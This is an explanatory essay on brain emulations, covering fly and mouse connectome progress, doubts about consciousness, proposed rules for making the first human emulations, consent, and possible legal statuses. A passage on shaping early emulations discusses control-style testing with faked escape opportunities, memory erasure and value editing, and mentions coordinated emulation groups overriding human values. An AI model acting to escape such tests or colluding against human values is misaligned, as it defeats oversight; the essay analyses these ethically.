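# Law and Institutions for Brain Emulations: Governing How Emulated Minds Are Made, Owned, Put to Work and Copied

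## What a brain emulation is and why existing law does not fit it

A brain emulation, also called an "upload" or "em", is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to think and act as the original would. Nobody has made one of a human being. Neuroscientists have built partial models of the brains of worms, fish and flies, and a field of fewer than 500 dedicated people is working towards larger animals. Philosophers and economists have asked what would happen to property, contracts, wages and votes if a person could exist as a computer file, since whoever controls a file can copy, store, alter or erase it.

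*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) describes the goal as a runnable program with a one-to-one relationship to the functions of the real brain, plus a virtual or physical body for it to act through. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) separates emulation from simulation. A simulation can produce the same outputs as its target by any means, while an emulation must produce them by implementing the same internal causes, "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". The hardest open question in the field is how much detail an emulation needs, whether that is the wiring, the chemistry around it, or single molecules.

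### From brain to program

Researchers first need recordings from the living brain of which neurons fire, when, and in response to what. They then scan the brain, which present methods destroy in the process. After death, technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. The main product is a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect and through how many synapses (the junctions where one cell influences another). The stored data do nothing until somebody runs them. The biological person the data came from is called the original.

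Turning a scan into a model means giving each neuron an equation. A common and very simple choice is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which adds up its inputs while some of the charge leaks away, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) describes the crudest way to add the wiring, which sets the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i at w × A(i, j). Here A(i, j) is the number of synapses from j to i, positive if they excite and negative if they inhibit, and w is a single constant for the entire brain. Synapse counts leave out the real strength of each synapse, its delay and the electrical properties of each cell, so modellers have to borrow those values from earlier experiments, guess them, or fit them to the recordings.

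Finally, the program needs surroundings to sense and a body to move. Events in a virtual world (or around a robot) stimulate the model's sensory neurons, and the model computes its next state. Its motor outputs then move the body, which changes what the senses receive. The host is whoever controls the hardware that runs all this.

A chatbot that imitates a dead relative goes through none of these steps. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a language model trained on someone's diary. It learns the patterns of the text and may reproduce the author's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds too little information to determine the state of its author's brain. AI systems trained on the writing of millions of people are not emulations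 either. They may match or exceed human abilities, but their structure does not come from any particular person's brain. An emulation therefore has at least some basis for claiming to be the original person, or to inherit that person's promises, while a chatbot has very little.

### Six assumptions that fail

Most of the legal problems arise because a host could do things to an emulation that nobody can do to a human being. Each of these things contradicts an assumption so basic that statutes rarely state it.

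- Anyone who holds a scan can start several copies from it, which ends the assumption that a name on a contract or an electoral roll picks out exactly one individual.
- A saved state, meaning a stored snapshot of an emulation at one moment, allows a restart from before a quarrel, a crime or a death, whereas the law treats a life as running once and in one direction.
- Faster or slower hardware changes how much an emulation lives through in a day, and legal deadlines, prison terms and working hours all presuppose that a day is about equally long for everyone.
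- Direct editing of memories and desires undercuts the assumption that a person's consent and testimony are that person's own.
- Erasing a program is an ordinary act of ownership, while the law of homicide presupposes that killing someone and disposing of a possession are never the same act.
- An emulation stops when its hardware stops, so it lacks the independence of a human being, who goes on existing without anybody's service contract.

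An emulation running at s times human speed lives through s × T days in a calendar period of T days. Thirty days' notice to leave a host would give an emulation running at 100 times human speed more than eight years of subjective time to find another host. At 1/120 of human speed, roughly the pace of the largest brain simulation so far, it would have six hours.

Existing law has rules for companies that merge, split or dissolve, and for missing people who return after a court has declared them dead. But each rule handles one kind of unusual event, and only for people or companies whose legal status is clear. Nobody has settled whether an emulation would be a legal person, and cheap copying could push pay very low for any worker who competes with copies.

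### The science in late 2026

Work on the fruit fly is furthest along. On 3 September 2026 the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology announced, in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), that an international team had mapped the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. The map contains 166,700 neurons, according to the press release, which WebWire carried as *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Mineault calls the inclusion of the nerve cord a potential game changer, because the cord carries the brain's commands to the body and so gives modellers a place to attach a body.

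The best-known working model is older, and Philip Shiu and colleagues published it in 2024. It uses about 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synapses from an earlier map of a female brain. They tuned only the constant w above, until stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 hertz drove one feeding neuron to about 80% of its maximum. Zanichelli and colleagues (Shiu is among them) report that the model then got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. That is impressive for one free parameter, but the test was narrow, and the simulated brain has no hormones, no learning, and no active neurons until someone stimulates them.

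Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, gave this model a virtual body in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company presented the result as a complete emulation. Its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The virtual fly follows taste cues to food, stops to groom when virtual dust gathers on its antennae, and eats. Brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. But only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which run from brain to body, affect what the body does, and separately trained controllers turn their signals into leg movements. The team chose by hand how strongly a given neuron affects turning. Visual signals reach the brain model but barely influence behaviour.

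Two weeks after the announcement, another group showed that a network built on a worm's connectome could also drive a digital fly body, as The Transmitter reported in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. So lifelike movement is weak evidence that the fly's wiring is producing it. Mineault was similarly skeptical of the hobbyist videos that followed the September map, in which fly brains appeared to play video games, and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of those whose code Mineault could find lacked a full loop from sensation to movement.

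The distance from there to a person is mostly a matter of scale, though not entirely. The table uses figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | about 140,000 | about 70 million | about 86 billion |
| Largest map at the level of synapses | whole brain and nerve cord | 1 mm³ of cortex (0.2% of the brain) | 1 mm³ of cortex (0.00007% of the brain) |
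| Storage for a whole-brain scan at 10 nanometres | 80 terabytes | 1 million terabytes | 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes |

The mapped cubic millimetre of mouse brain holds some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and current projects aim to map ten times that volume. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, recalls that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected mapping the whole mouse brain to take up to 17 years, with imaging costing $200–300 million and human proofreading another $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks the job would take about five years and $100 million. The estimates have fallen because a gel swells tissue until ordinary light microscopes can trace it, protein labels give each neuron its own colour, and AI software does much of the proofreading.

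These sums are easier to compare as a price per neuron. Recent work on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron. At that rate, a mouse would cost $7 billion and a human $8.6 trillion. Schons's mouse figure implies about $1.40 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a short summary of the survey, gives $100 billion as the budget threshold for a human connectome, or about $1.16 per neuron, and projects a price near $1 by 2030. The cost per neuron was about $16,500 in the 1980s, so the projection is not absurd. But mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled than a fish's, and nobody has yet traced a whole mammalian brain. For the human sample, experts needed more than three and a half hours to correct each neuron, and the original release included 104 finished neurons. Checking 86 billion by hand at that pace would take around 150 million working years, so a human connectome depends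 on software to do this work.

More money may not solve the recording problem. No team has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best attempts reach about 80% in the zebrafish larva and half in the worm C. elegans, which has only around 300 neurons. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer millimetre or so of a mouse's brain. Surgeons have recorded about a hundred human neurons at a time from one probe. Modellers of mammal brains would therefore have to infer what each neuron does from its structure and chemistry, which they cannot yet do even for small brains.

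Computing power is less of an obstacle. In a test of hardware, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on some 14,000 graphics processors, at between 1/65 and 1/119 of real-time speed. The simulation did not emulate any person's brain, and its wiring was based on MRI scans with three-millimetre voxels and a good deal of statistical guesswork.

The survey's summary suggests that emulations of insects and other animals with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. Schons expects a human emulation "in the next few decades", and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives much the same range. These forecasts come from people who work in the field and want others to fund it, and they also leave out a philosophical worry.

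### Mandelbaum's doubts

Eric Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, argues that enthusiasts have misjudged both how hard emulation is and what it would deliver. Emulation appeals to them because it seems to require only copying the brain's parts and their connections, without a theory of the mind. Mandelbaum objects that serotonin, dopamine, hormones and many other chemicals also change what neurons do, and a wiring diagram shows none of them. In the worm, these chemicals can influence every neuron and synapse. A sedative can transform a person's state of mind without changing the wiring. If emulation must capture detail below the level of the neuron, it needs far more data and understanding, and if it must capture detail at the level of molecules, it may never be practical.

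A separate doubt is whether an emulation would be conscious. On two of the theories that Mandelbaum considers, a mental state is conscious because of its role, either because another thought monitors it or because it is available throughout the mind for reasoning and speech. A program could reproduce either role. On a third theory, defended by the philosopher Ned Block, consciousness depends on the particular electrical and chemical mechanisms of brains, so a program would lack it however well it behaved. Block cites an old experiment in which people glimpsed twelve letters. They could afterwards report three or four from whichever row the experimenter picked, but only three or four in total when asked for all the letters. They seem to have seen more than they could report, so Block concludes that being available for report cannot be what makes a state conscious. Mandelbaum does not endorse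 Block's theory but insists that it is still viable. If desire requires feeling, an emulation without feelings might want nothing, and so do no work.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, replies that the first two points are true but not new. Nearly everyone in the debate already expected that wiring alone would not be enough, and nobody knows how to test for consciousness in anything. Hanson rejects the point about motivation. An emulation by definition responds to inputs as its original would, so it would take a job, complain about the hours and respond to incentives. Employers have never needed to know whether their staff have real desires or perfect imitations of them. A commenter on Hanson's post, a former student of Mandelbaum's, objected that Mandelbaum meant a copy of the wiring alone, which might well behave differently from its original.

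The commenter seems right about what Mandelbaum meant, but the correction does little to support the conclusion. A program that sat inert for lack of motivation would be a failed attempt at an emulation. The worry about chemistry is therefore a reason to expect emulations later, or never. The survey raises the same worry and lists the chemical signals as largely missing from today's models. Uncertainty about consciousness is harder to dismiss, because it would remain even if an emulation behaved flawlessly. Although an employer could ignore that uncertainty, a court would have to address it when deciding whether deleting an emulation is killing.

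The legal questions are therefore about what rules would serve if emulations work, and most people who have written on them assume for the sake of argument that they will. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) applies standard economics to a society of competing copies. Nick Bostrom, who wrote the field's 2008 technical roadmap with Sandberg, has asked what such competition might do to the values of digital minds, and whether only a single world authority could restrain it. Sandberg has also written on the ethics of the research, including what experimenters might owe to emulated animals. Carl Shulman has described groups of related copies whose members would accept their own deletion to advance shared aims. The philosopher Bartek Chomanski has examined the political institutions under which emulations might live.

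## Rules for making the first emulations

A regulator could step in at four points on the way to a human emulation: when researchers emulate animals, when they model parts of human brains, when they first scan a whole human brain, and when they first run the result. The scan and the run need separate permissions because a running emulation might have feelings, while stored data do not. Those two stages would also be the easiest to police, because the equipment they require would be hard to hide. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an assessment from 2026, estimates that scanning one human brain within a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, and that running the emulation at human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI processors. Rules for animal work and partial models will be needed sooner but will be harder to enforce,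 because that work takes much less equipment.

### Emulated animals and pieces of human brain

According to Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*, Sandberg expects the earliest attempts to use animals with well-defined nervous systems, such as pond snails and fruit flies, before vertebrates. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed a "principle of analogy" for all of them. In the version that BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes, researchers should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original animal and treat it accordingly. Writing such a rule doesn't require solving the problem of consciousness. Sandberg (2015), in *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, suggested that an experiment too painful to perform on a living mouse may also be too painful to perform on an emulated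 one. Sandberg has also proposed giving virtual mice virtual painkillers, as Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reported. Much of the principle's appeal is that a committee that already reviews mouse experiments could apply it immediately.

The principle carries over the gaps in animal law along with the protections. European law on animal experiments covers vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, but not flies, so by analogy Eon Systems' virtual fly would need no permit. Emulations also allow experiments that rules for live animals don't address. A laboratory could run the same painful hour ten thousand times from one saved state, and it would be unclear whether it had used one mouse or ten thousand. If each run might hurt, the principle only makes sense when the committee counts runs. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* notes that virtual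 animals might one day replace real ones in research, but in the talk that Gizmodo covered, Sandberg pointed out that making the emulations accurate will probably require tests on live animals first.

Analogy is less helpful for a model of part of a human brain, because it resembles no creature that the law already protects. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, mention a 2024 study that simulated the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease and remarked in passing that virtual interventions, unlike those on patients, have no limits. That is surely right for a small enough network. Sandberg, who used to build neural networks, told Live Science about switching off the office computer one evening and realising that this deleted one. The network was simpler than the chemistry of bacteria, but Sandberg realised that a more complex one might be worth caring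 about. Nobody knows how complex it would have to be. Bradley and Saad suggest, among other things, prohibiting particular designs that show the main indicators of consciousness. For partial models, that could mean listing brain systems that nobody may connect together without a licence.

### Metzinger's ban

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on "synthetic phenomenology", meaning conscious experience in artificial systems. The ban would cover all research that aims at artificial consciousness or "knowingly risks" it. Metzinger wants a research programme that would gradually replace the ban with finer restrictions. An earlier policy paper, *Should we fear* (2018), proposed a moratorium to European Union politicians.

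Metzinger's best-known argument against making conscious machines dates from 2003, and Gizmodo quotes it at length. He imagines scientists asking for money to engineer human infants with cognitive and emotional deficits, to study how such children develop. He argues that no ethics committee in a democracy should agree. The first conscious machines could be very like those infants, since early versions would have all kinds of defects and might experience them. The machines would also have no representative on the committee. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, raises another worry from the same literature, that researchers may be unable to tell when a system has become conscious, and so would not know there was any suffering to stop.

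A scientist who accepts the principle of analogy has to believe that a good mouse emulation could be conscious, so running one "knowingly risks" artificial consciousness. Metzinger's wording would therefore forbid almost everything that Sandberg's principle would allow if the emulations were given painkillers, and a government would have to choose between the two.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that Metzinger's argument contains a category error common in discussions of AI and is unsound as it stands. Even if that objection is right, it doesn't show that the research is safe. Bradley and Saad think it is unreasonable, on present evidence, to assign less than a 1% chance that a human emulation has interests comparable to a person's. They argue that even 1% is far more risk than airlines or drinks companies are allowed to impose on the public. On that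 view, opponents of the ban would have to be extraordinarily confident that emulations feel nothing.

The practical objections are more damaging. Bradley and Saad also consider a global moratorium, but admit that the option is short-lived and perhaps unrealistic. If human emulation takes a few more decades, as people in the field expect, a ban that lapses in 2050 might cover mostly animals and expire just as the human work began. One milder measure they suggest is a tax set by multiplying two scores, one for how many signs of moral status a system shows and one for how badly its owner would be treating it if it had that status. A human emulation would score near the top on the first from the day it ran, so its owner could lower the tax only by treating it better.

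### Is it safer to hurry?

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. If computers keep improving for decades before neuroscientists solve the last remaining problem, whoever controls the first working emulation could immediately run an enormous number of copies. Sandberg modelled when emulation might arrive and found that such "extreme overshoots" in capacity are possible.

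Current hardware figures support the argument. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the world's stock of AI processors at the equivalent of 40 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2026. At 20,000 chips per emulation, the whole stock could run 2,000 emulations, and 1% of it could run 20. The forecast for the end of 2027 is 100 million chips, 2.5 times as many. If the stock kept growing at that rate for the ten years after 2026, 1% of it could run about 190,000 emulations.

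Eckersley and Sandberg also thought, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because this would increase the initial population of emulations. Presumably scans would pile up until somebody learned to run them. The cost would fall on the people scanned, who would have to agree at a time when nobody could tell them what running the scan involved. (Much of the rest of their case turns on whether computers can be kept secure, a subject for a later section.)

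Some people who worry about AI think that hurrying to make brain emulations would be a serious mistake. They accept that a complete human emulation could be very useful, since it would come with human values. But some parts of the brain are much harder to record and model than others, so researchers will have working models of some parts long before they can emulate a whole person. AI developers could take a model of how the cortex learns and build something powerful that lacks human values. On this view, a project that gets anywhere between 5% and 95% of the way does harm, and most projects would stall in that range. Using machine learning to fill the gaps makes things worse, because it is much easier to train a model to be useful than to train it to be a particular human. A secret project might avoid the problem if it never leaked, but an effort that size would be hard to keep secret.

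The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect is uncertain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day, since neuroscience now contributes little to AI progress. This is reassuring about small grants but less so about a crash programme, and the objection was always to projects that make serious progress. Some who raise this objection are not very worried about mapping the brain's wiring, as long as nobody is trying to work out its learning algorithm. To that extent they agree with Eckersley and Sandberg that scanning should come before understanding.

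A more hopeful argument is that early emulation could give researchers more time to make AI safe. *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk by Salamon on joint work with Shulman, treated emulation as a temporary stage on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Emulated researchers would end that stage by designing AGI faster than biological researchers could, but they might also design it more carefully. If one project were four years ahead of its rivals and could run its emulations at 1,000 times human speed, it would have 4,000 subjective years for safety work. Computers would also seem to improve more slowly to sped-up researchers, who would have longer to study each generation of AI. Salamon was least sure whether emulation could be made to arrive first, because better hardware, brain imaging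 and computational neuroscience all speed up brain-like AI too.

Salamon's plan needs many fast emulations, whereas Eckersley and Sandberg expect early emulation to be safer because the emulations would be few and slow. With a four-year lead, twenty emulations working at human speed would do only as much work as twenty people could in four years. It may also be too late for anyone to control whether emulation or AGI arrives first. According to the 2026 assessment, it is very unlikely that anyone will have scanned a human brain before AGI, and emulation would probably take roughly another year after that, even with superintelligent help. Its summary describes emulation as valuable mainly if a worldwide halt to AI gives emulation technology time to mature. Without a halt, emulation would arrive late, when computers are plentiful, which is the situation Eckersley and Sandberg wanted to avoid.

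### Testing before the first run

The worst outcome for a first human emulation may be that it only partly works. In a passage that BioEdge quotes, Sandberg argues that if the law forbids switching off a biological human in a given condition, it should also forbid switching off an emulation in that condition. Laboratories could then accumulate emulation "patients" who have no realistic prospect of a cure and from whom researchers learn nothing. At 20,000 processors each, keeping even a few running would be ruinously expensive. In a talk that Gizmodo reported, Sandberg warned that some emulations might have lives not worth living and be unable to say so.

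A laboratory has a strong reason to test fidelity before running any emulation, but most tests of a mind require the mind to be running. Beforehand, the laboratory can compare its models of single neurons and small circuits with recordings from living tissue, and test the entire process on animals. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* recommends emulating at least one complete mouse brain, and perhaps monkey brains as well, before any human one. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that discovers after a human scan that it failed to record some crucial molecule cannot scan that brain again.

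Learning is the hardest part of an emulation to check. Most current models are "frozen", meaning the connections between neurons never change, and might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes without being able to form a memory. The rules by which connections change over hours and days seem delicate. Antidepressants, sedatives, lost sleep and even a difference in one gene can affect learning, mood or thinking. An emulation with slightly wrong rules would probably be coherent and recognisable, but its personality and emotions could drift as they might under years of medication.

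An emulation could pass a long interview with the original person's family on its first day and have a different temperament a month later. A fidelity standard should therefore specify how long the match must last, and animal emulations should meet it over weeks of simulated life before anyone tries to emulate a human. The required accuracy should also rise with the stakes. The fly model gets about one prediction in eleven wrong, which is acceptable for a feeding circuit but would be alarming for a person's memory.

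If a run goes wrong, the host can at least pause it and keep the saved state. Sandberg asked whether flawed emulations should then stay in storage indefinitely, and there is no comfortable answer. Pausing at the first sign of distress still seems the right rule for early runs, because it stops the suffering without destroying anything.

### Whom to scan first

Present scanning methods would kill a living volunteer, and in most countries the volunteer's written consent would not protect the laboratory from a homicide charge. The first people emulated will therefore probably be those who agreed in advance to a scan after death, or perhaps terminally ill people in places that permit assisted dying. Terminally ill volunteers would need particular protection, because someone with weeks to live may accept almost any terms.

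Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, offer the most detailed selection procedure. They borrow from NASA, whose early astronauts were volunteers and spent a year in training, with about 570 hours of classes. A similar period would let researchers get to know the candidates and give them time to withdraw. They adopt the Human Genome Project's bar on staff, who might feel pressure to take part, and extend it to the families of staff. They also cite the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for medical research, which covers identifiable human data as well as patients. Arguably it would also cover research on the running emulation.

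Some of their rules fit destructive scanning badly. They propose an age range of 21 to 65 so that donors are in their mental prime, but most people who die of natural causes in rich countries are over 65. They also worry that a donor might regret the decision and find that ethics rules forbid turning the emulation off, but if the scan destroys the donor's brain, only the emulation is left to regret it.

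They want the first person emulated to be a contented, honest and competent researcher who cares about the welfare of others and has little interest in power, and they advise against choosing by popular vote. Part of their reasoning is that an emulation will inevitably become superintelligent, which seems too strong given how slow and expensive early ones would be. A better reason to choose carefully is that copying could spread one person's habits and loyalties to a large share of all emulations. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, warned that closely coordinated groups of related emulations could override human values.

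Feygin and colleagues would also like the person to be passive and averse to conflict, which looks like a mistake. Such a person would be easy to manage, but might also put up with pain or confusion without mentioning it. Complaints are some of the best evidence a laboratory will have that something is wrong.

### Shaping the first emulations, and whether they can agree to it

Shulman proposes selecting, testing and cultivating benevolent early emulations, so that those who shape what follows are trustworthy. Saved states would let a host test an emulation in a way no employer has been able to test a worker, by restarting the same person from the same moment, changing one circumstance and seeing what happens. Salamon described repeatedly testing someone in this way before placing them in a carefully limited role, compared the result to the Panopticon (a prison designed for constant observation),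 and conceded that moral objections might rule it out.

Bradley and Saad set out those objections through an imagined emulation called Emma. A company called OpenMind builds her in 2080 from the averaged scans of thousands of volunteers. Her mind is incoherent for the equivalent of millions of years. Once she can think, OpenMind fakes opportunities for her to escape or to harm people, and whenever she chooses badly it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. It stages betrayals and bereavements to see whether her loyalty survives, and it resets her to her most productive moods. By the public release, she and her copies have gone through about ten billion subjective years of tests.

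Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this story. OpenMind creates Emma for use, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political say. They add that the company would also have to show that it had missed nothing, including harms that no human could imagine. They argue that making a powerful mind safe pushes its makers towards each of these acts, and that deception, brainwashing and surveillance are central to the method, but they do not predict that emulations will be treated like this.

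A pleasant later life for Emma does not make up for the wrong done to the early Emmas, though OpenMind might argue that it does. Many of them no longer exist, and benefiting one person does not repair a wrong to another. Bradley and Saad reject another defence OpenMind might offer, that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise win the race. They argue that if every company reasons this way, the companies create the race they fear.

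Bradley and Saad think consent does not justify OpenMind's treatment of Emma. She could not consent to the process that first made her able to consent. OpenMind could not inform her, because its tests depend on deceiving her. Her mind changes so much that her agreement at one stage is little evidence that she would agree at the next. Because the treatment is harmful and mostly benefits others, the evidence of her consent would have to be unusually good, as it must be when someone offers a kidney to a stranger.

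An emulation of one particular person starts from a better position, because the original formed values in the ordinary way and could refuse before being scanned. One respondent to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey about preserving people in the hope of reviving them, commented that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would by definition remain enthusiastic. Someone with philosophical reservations, the respondent added, would probably be unhappy to wake up as software. This is a good argument for turning away people who have such reservations.

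Chomanski points out, however, that an emulation cannot accept or refuse its own creation, so its makers make it dependent on them without its consent. Whether the original person's consent counts as the emulation's depends on whether the two are the same person, which philosophers have not settled. A laboratory can partly avoid the question by asking the emulation for consent as soon as it wakes and at intervals afterward, and ending the tests the first time it refuses. The laboratory would also need to set aside money beforehand to keep running an emulation that refuses to be tested but wants to live.

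On those terms, prior consent could cover a good deal. A volunteer can agree to spend a year in a closed virtual environment under constant observation, and even to some unannounced tests, much as patients in drug trials agree not to know whether they are getting the drug. It is harder to believe that anyone could meaningfully agree to ten thousand restarts, or to a staged bereavement in each. The original person's consent also counts for less if poor fidelity has changed the emulation's temperament, which is most likely in the first emulations.

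Consent is least useful for cultivation, because once a host has edited an emulation's values, the emulation's approval is partly a product of the edit. The host could restart a state saved before the edit and ask that copy, but then there would be another being to look after, which is close to Bradley and Saad's complaint about keeping backups of Emma. A defensible rule for the first emulations would let laboratories select benevolent people and test their emulations within limits the originals had agreed to, but forbid editing the emulations' values. This would give up some of the safety Shulman sought. The loss may be smaller than it sounds, because an emulation of a well-chosen person starts with that person's values, whereas OpenMind had to create Emma's.

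## Whether an emulation is a person in law

Suppose a woman called Anna agrees to a destructive brain scan and dies in it. She owned a house, drew a pension, and had a husband and a daughter. Some months later, a laboratory starts an emulation that remembers her life, answers to her name, and asks for her passport, house and pension. Whoever handles the request has to decide whether the emulation has moral status (whether its interests matter for its own sake), whether it is a legal person, and whether it is the same legal person as Anna.

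Legal personhood and the capacity to be hurt nearly always go together in adult humans, but not in other entities. A company is a legal person, though nobody thinks that dissolving one hurts it. A dog can be hurt, and many states have welfare laws to protect it, but as Alexander and Simon note in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), those laws do not make animals persons. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* observes that the American states that have denied personhood to AI have also declared embryos to be people. Legislators evidently grant personhood on grounds other than what an entity can currently think or feel.

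An emulation could be a person without being the same person as Anna. An identical twin of hers, for example, would be a person with full moral status but would have no claim on her pension. Even if Ned Block is right and an emulation feels nothing, a government might still let it carry on as Anna because her bank and her tenants would find that convenient. Alexander and Simon trace the law's interest in identity to John Locke, who called "person" a forensic term. A court can fairly hold someone to a promise or punish them for a crime only if they are the person who made the promise or committed the crime.

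### Equal status, unequal treatment

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) "very tentatively" offer two principles about moral status. Under their Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. Under their Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, the same is true of two such beings that "differ only in how they came into existence". So running on chips or having been built by technicians would not lower the moral status of Anna's emulation. The principles are mainly meant to stop digital minds from becoming "an abused subordinate caste".

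Both principles apply only where the conscious experience is the same, so Block could accept them and still deny that they ever cover an emulation. Bostrom and Shulman separately claim that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious. Anyone who doubts that claim has little reason to apply the principles to emulations.

They allow two possible exceptions. First, relationships may affect moral status. The philosopher Mary Ann Warren thinks that babies and pets have a higher status than their own abilities would give them, because of their ties to beings of higher status. Second, a being's status may also depend on what it could easily have been. The philosopher Shelly Kagan holds that a human with a severe cognitive disability has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because a very similar process would have produced a typical human.

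These would mostly raise an emulation's status, even though they look like ways to rank digital minds lower. Anna's emulation has a husband and a daughter who may love it. If the scan missed something and the emulation woke badly impaired, Kagan's reasoning would still place it above an animal of similar ability, because a slightly better scan would have produced a normal adult. That would help the damaged emulations that Sandberg worries about.

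Equal moral status does not require identical treatment. In Bostrom and Shulman's examples, a young patient may have a better claim to a life-saving treatment than an old one, having more to gain from it, and parents owe their own children more than they owe strangers. Governments might also have "overriding practical reasons" to discriminate in law, for instance to limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies. Because digital minds are easy to copy, they may need different rules on reproduction. Bostrom and Shulman also accept that the principles may need narrowing to be politically feasible. Each concession is sensible, but together they could help a hostile legislature justify a lot of discrimination, and Anna's pension fund could likewise call its reasons for not paying practical.

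### Four possible statuses

Someone who accepts both principles still has to decide what legal status Anna's emulation should have. A legal system could treat it as property, as a juristic person like a company, as a new natural person, or as Anna herself.

| Status of the emulation | Passport | House | Pension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | none | goes to Anna's heirs | ends at her death |
| Juristic person | none | a company can hold it, if Anna arranged this | ends at her death |
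| New natural person | a new one, if some country accepts it as a citizen | it can inherit, if Anna provided for this | ends at her death |
| Continuation of Anna | hers stays valid | it already owns the house | continues, perhaps forever |

The law could treat an emulation as **property**. In a short essay, *The Right to be Uploaded*, Muzyka (2013) describes the owner's power over it: "We can play you, we can freeze you, we can rewind you". Muzyka expects owners to want servants, and to alter minds severely to remove any aggression or depression. The law could give emulations some protection by treating them like human remains, which nobody may desecrate. A family might then keep a relative's emulation much as people keep an urn, and switch it on for birthdays and anniversaries. Muzyka thinks being kept this way could drive anyone insane.

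Another of Muzyka's variants treats emulations like livestock, with some rights but no personhood. An owner could not harmfully alter an emulation and could dispose of it only in ways the law allowed, but could still send it to do work that would kill a human. Muzyka compares this to the Roman definition of a slave as a talking instrument, and thinks it more likely than it sounds, because lawyers tend to connect being human with having a body and human parents. Anna's emulation might face the further indignity of being part of her estate, so that her daughter would inherit it along with the house.

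**Juristic person.** Anna could gain some of the powers of a juristic person under existing company law. *Human Indignity* (Yampolskiy, 2018) describes a scheme devised by the law professor Shawn Bayern. Somebody forms a limited liability company and signs an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a program decides. The founder then withdraws, leaving a company with no members and potentially no end date. The company can own property, sign contracts and hire lawyers, and the program in effect exercises those rights. Yampolskiy lists an uploaded human mind among the things that could control such a company. Anna could have set one up before the scan and transferred the house to it.

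The arrangement does nothing to protect the emulation, which remains a program on a server that somebody owns, so deleting it would be damage to property. Governments can also dissolve the companies they create, a power that Alexander and Simon call the corporate equivalent of a kill switch. They quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says corporate personhood "barely touches the problem of slavery and murder". That seems right, although a company is a decent way for an emulation to hold property such as a house.

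**New natural person.** Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, contrast the "fictional" personhood of companies with legal identity, which is a state's recognition that a natural person exists. States usually give this recognition by issuing a birth certificate. Unlike a company, a person recognised in this way cannot be dissolved at the state's discretion, so an emulation with this status would have a right to life.

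Muzyka's version treats the emulation as an adult descendant with the original's surname and a name of its own. It would be responsible for its own actions from the start, but would not share the original's copyrights or seats on company boards. Muzyka devised this model for cases where the original is still alive, and also considered keeping the emulation paused until the original died, or making it the original's ward for three to five years, like an adolescent, with the original countersigning most of what it did. Muzyka noticed a flaw in wardship, which is that an emulation of a five-year-old could be a legal adult when the original was ten. Because Anna is dead, the descendant model fits her case better than either alternative.

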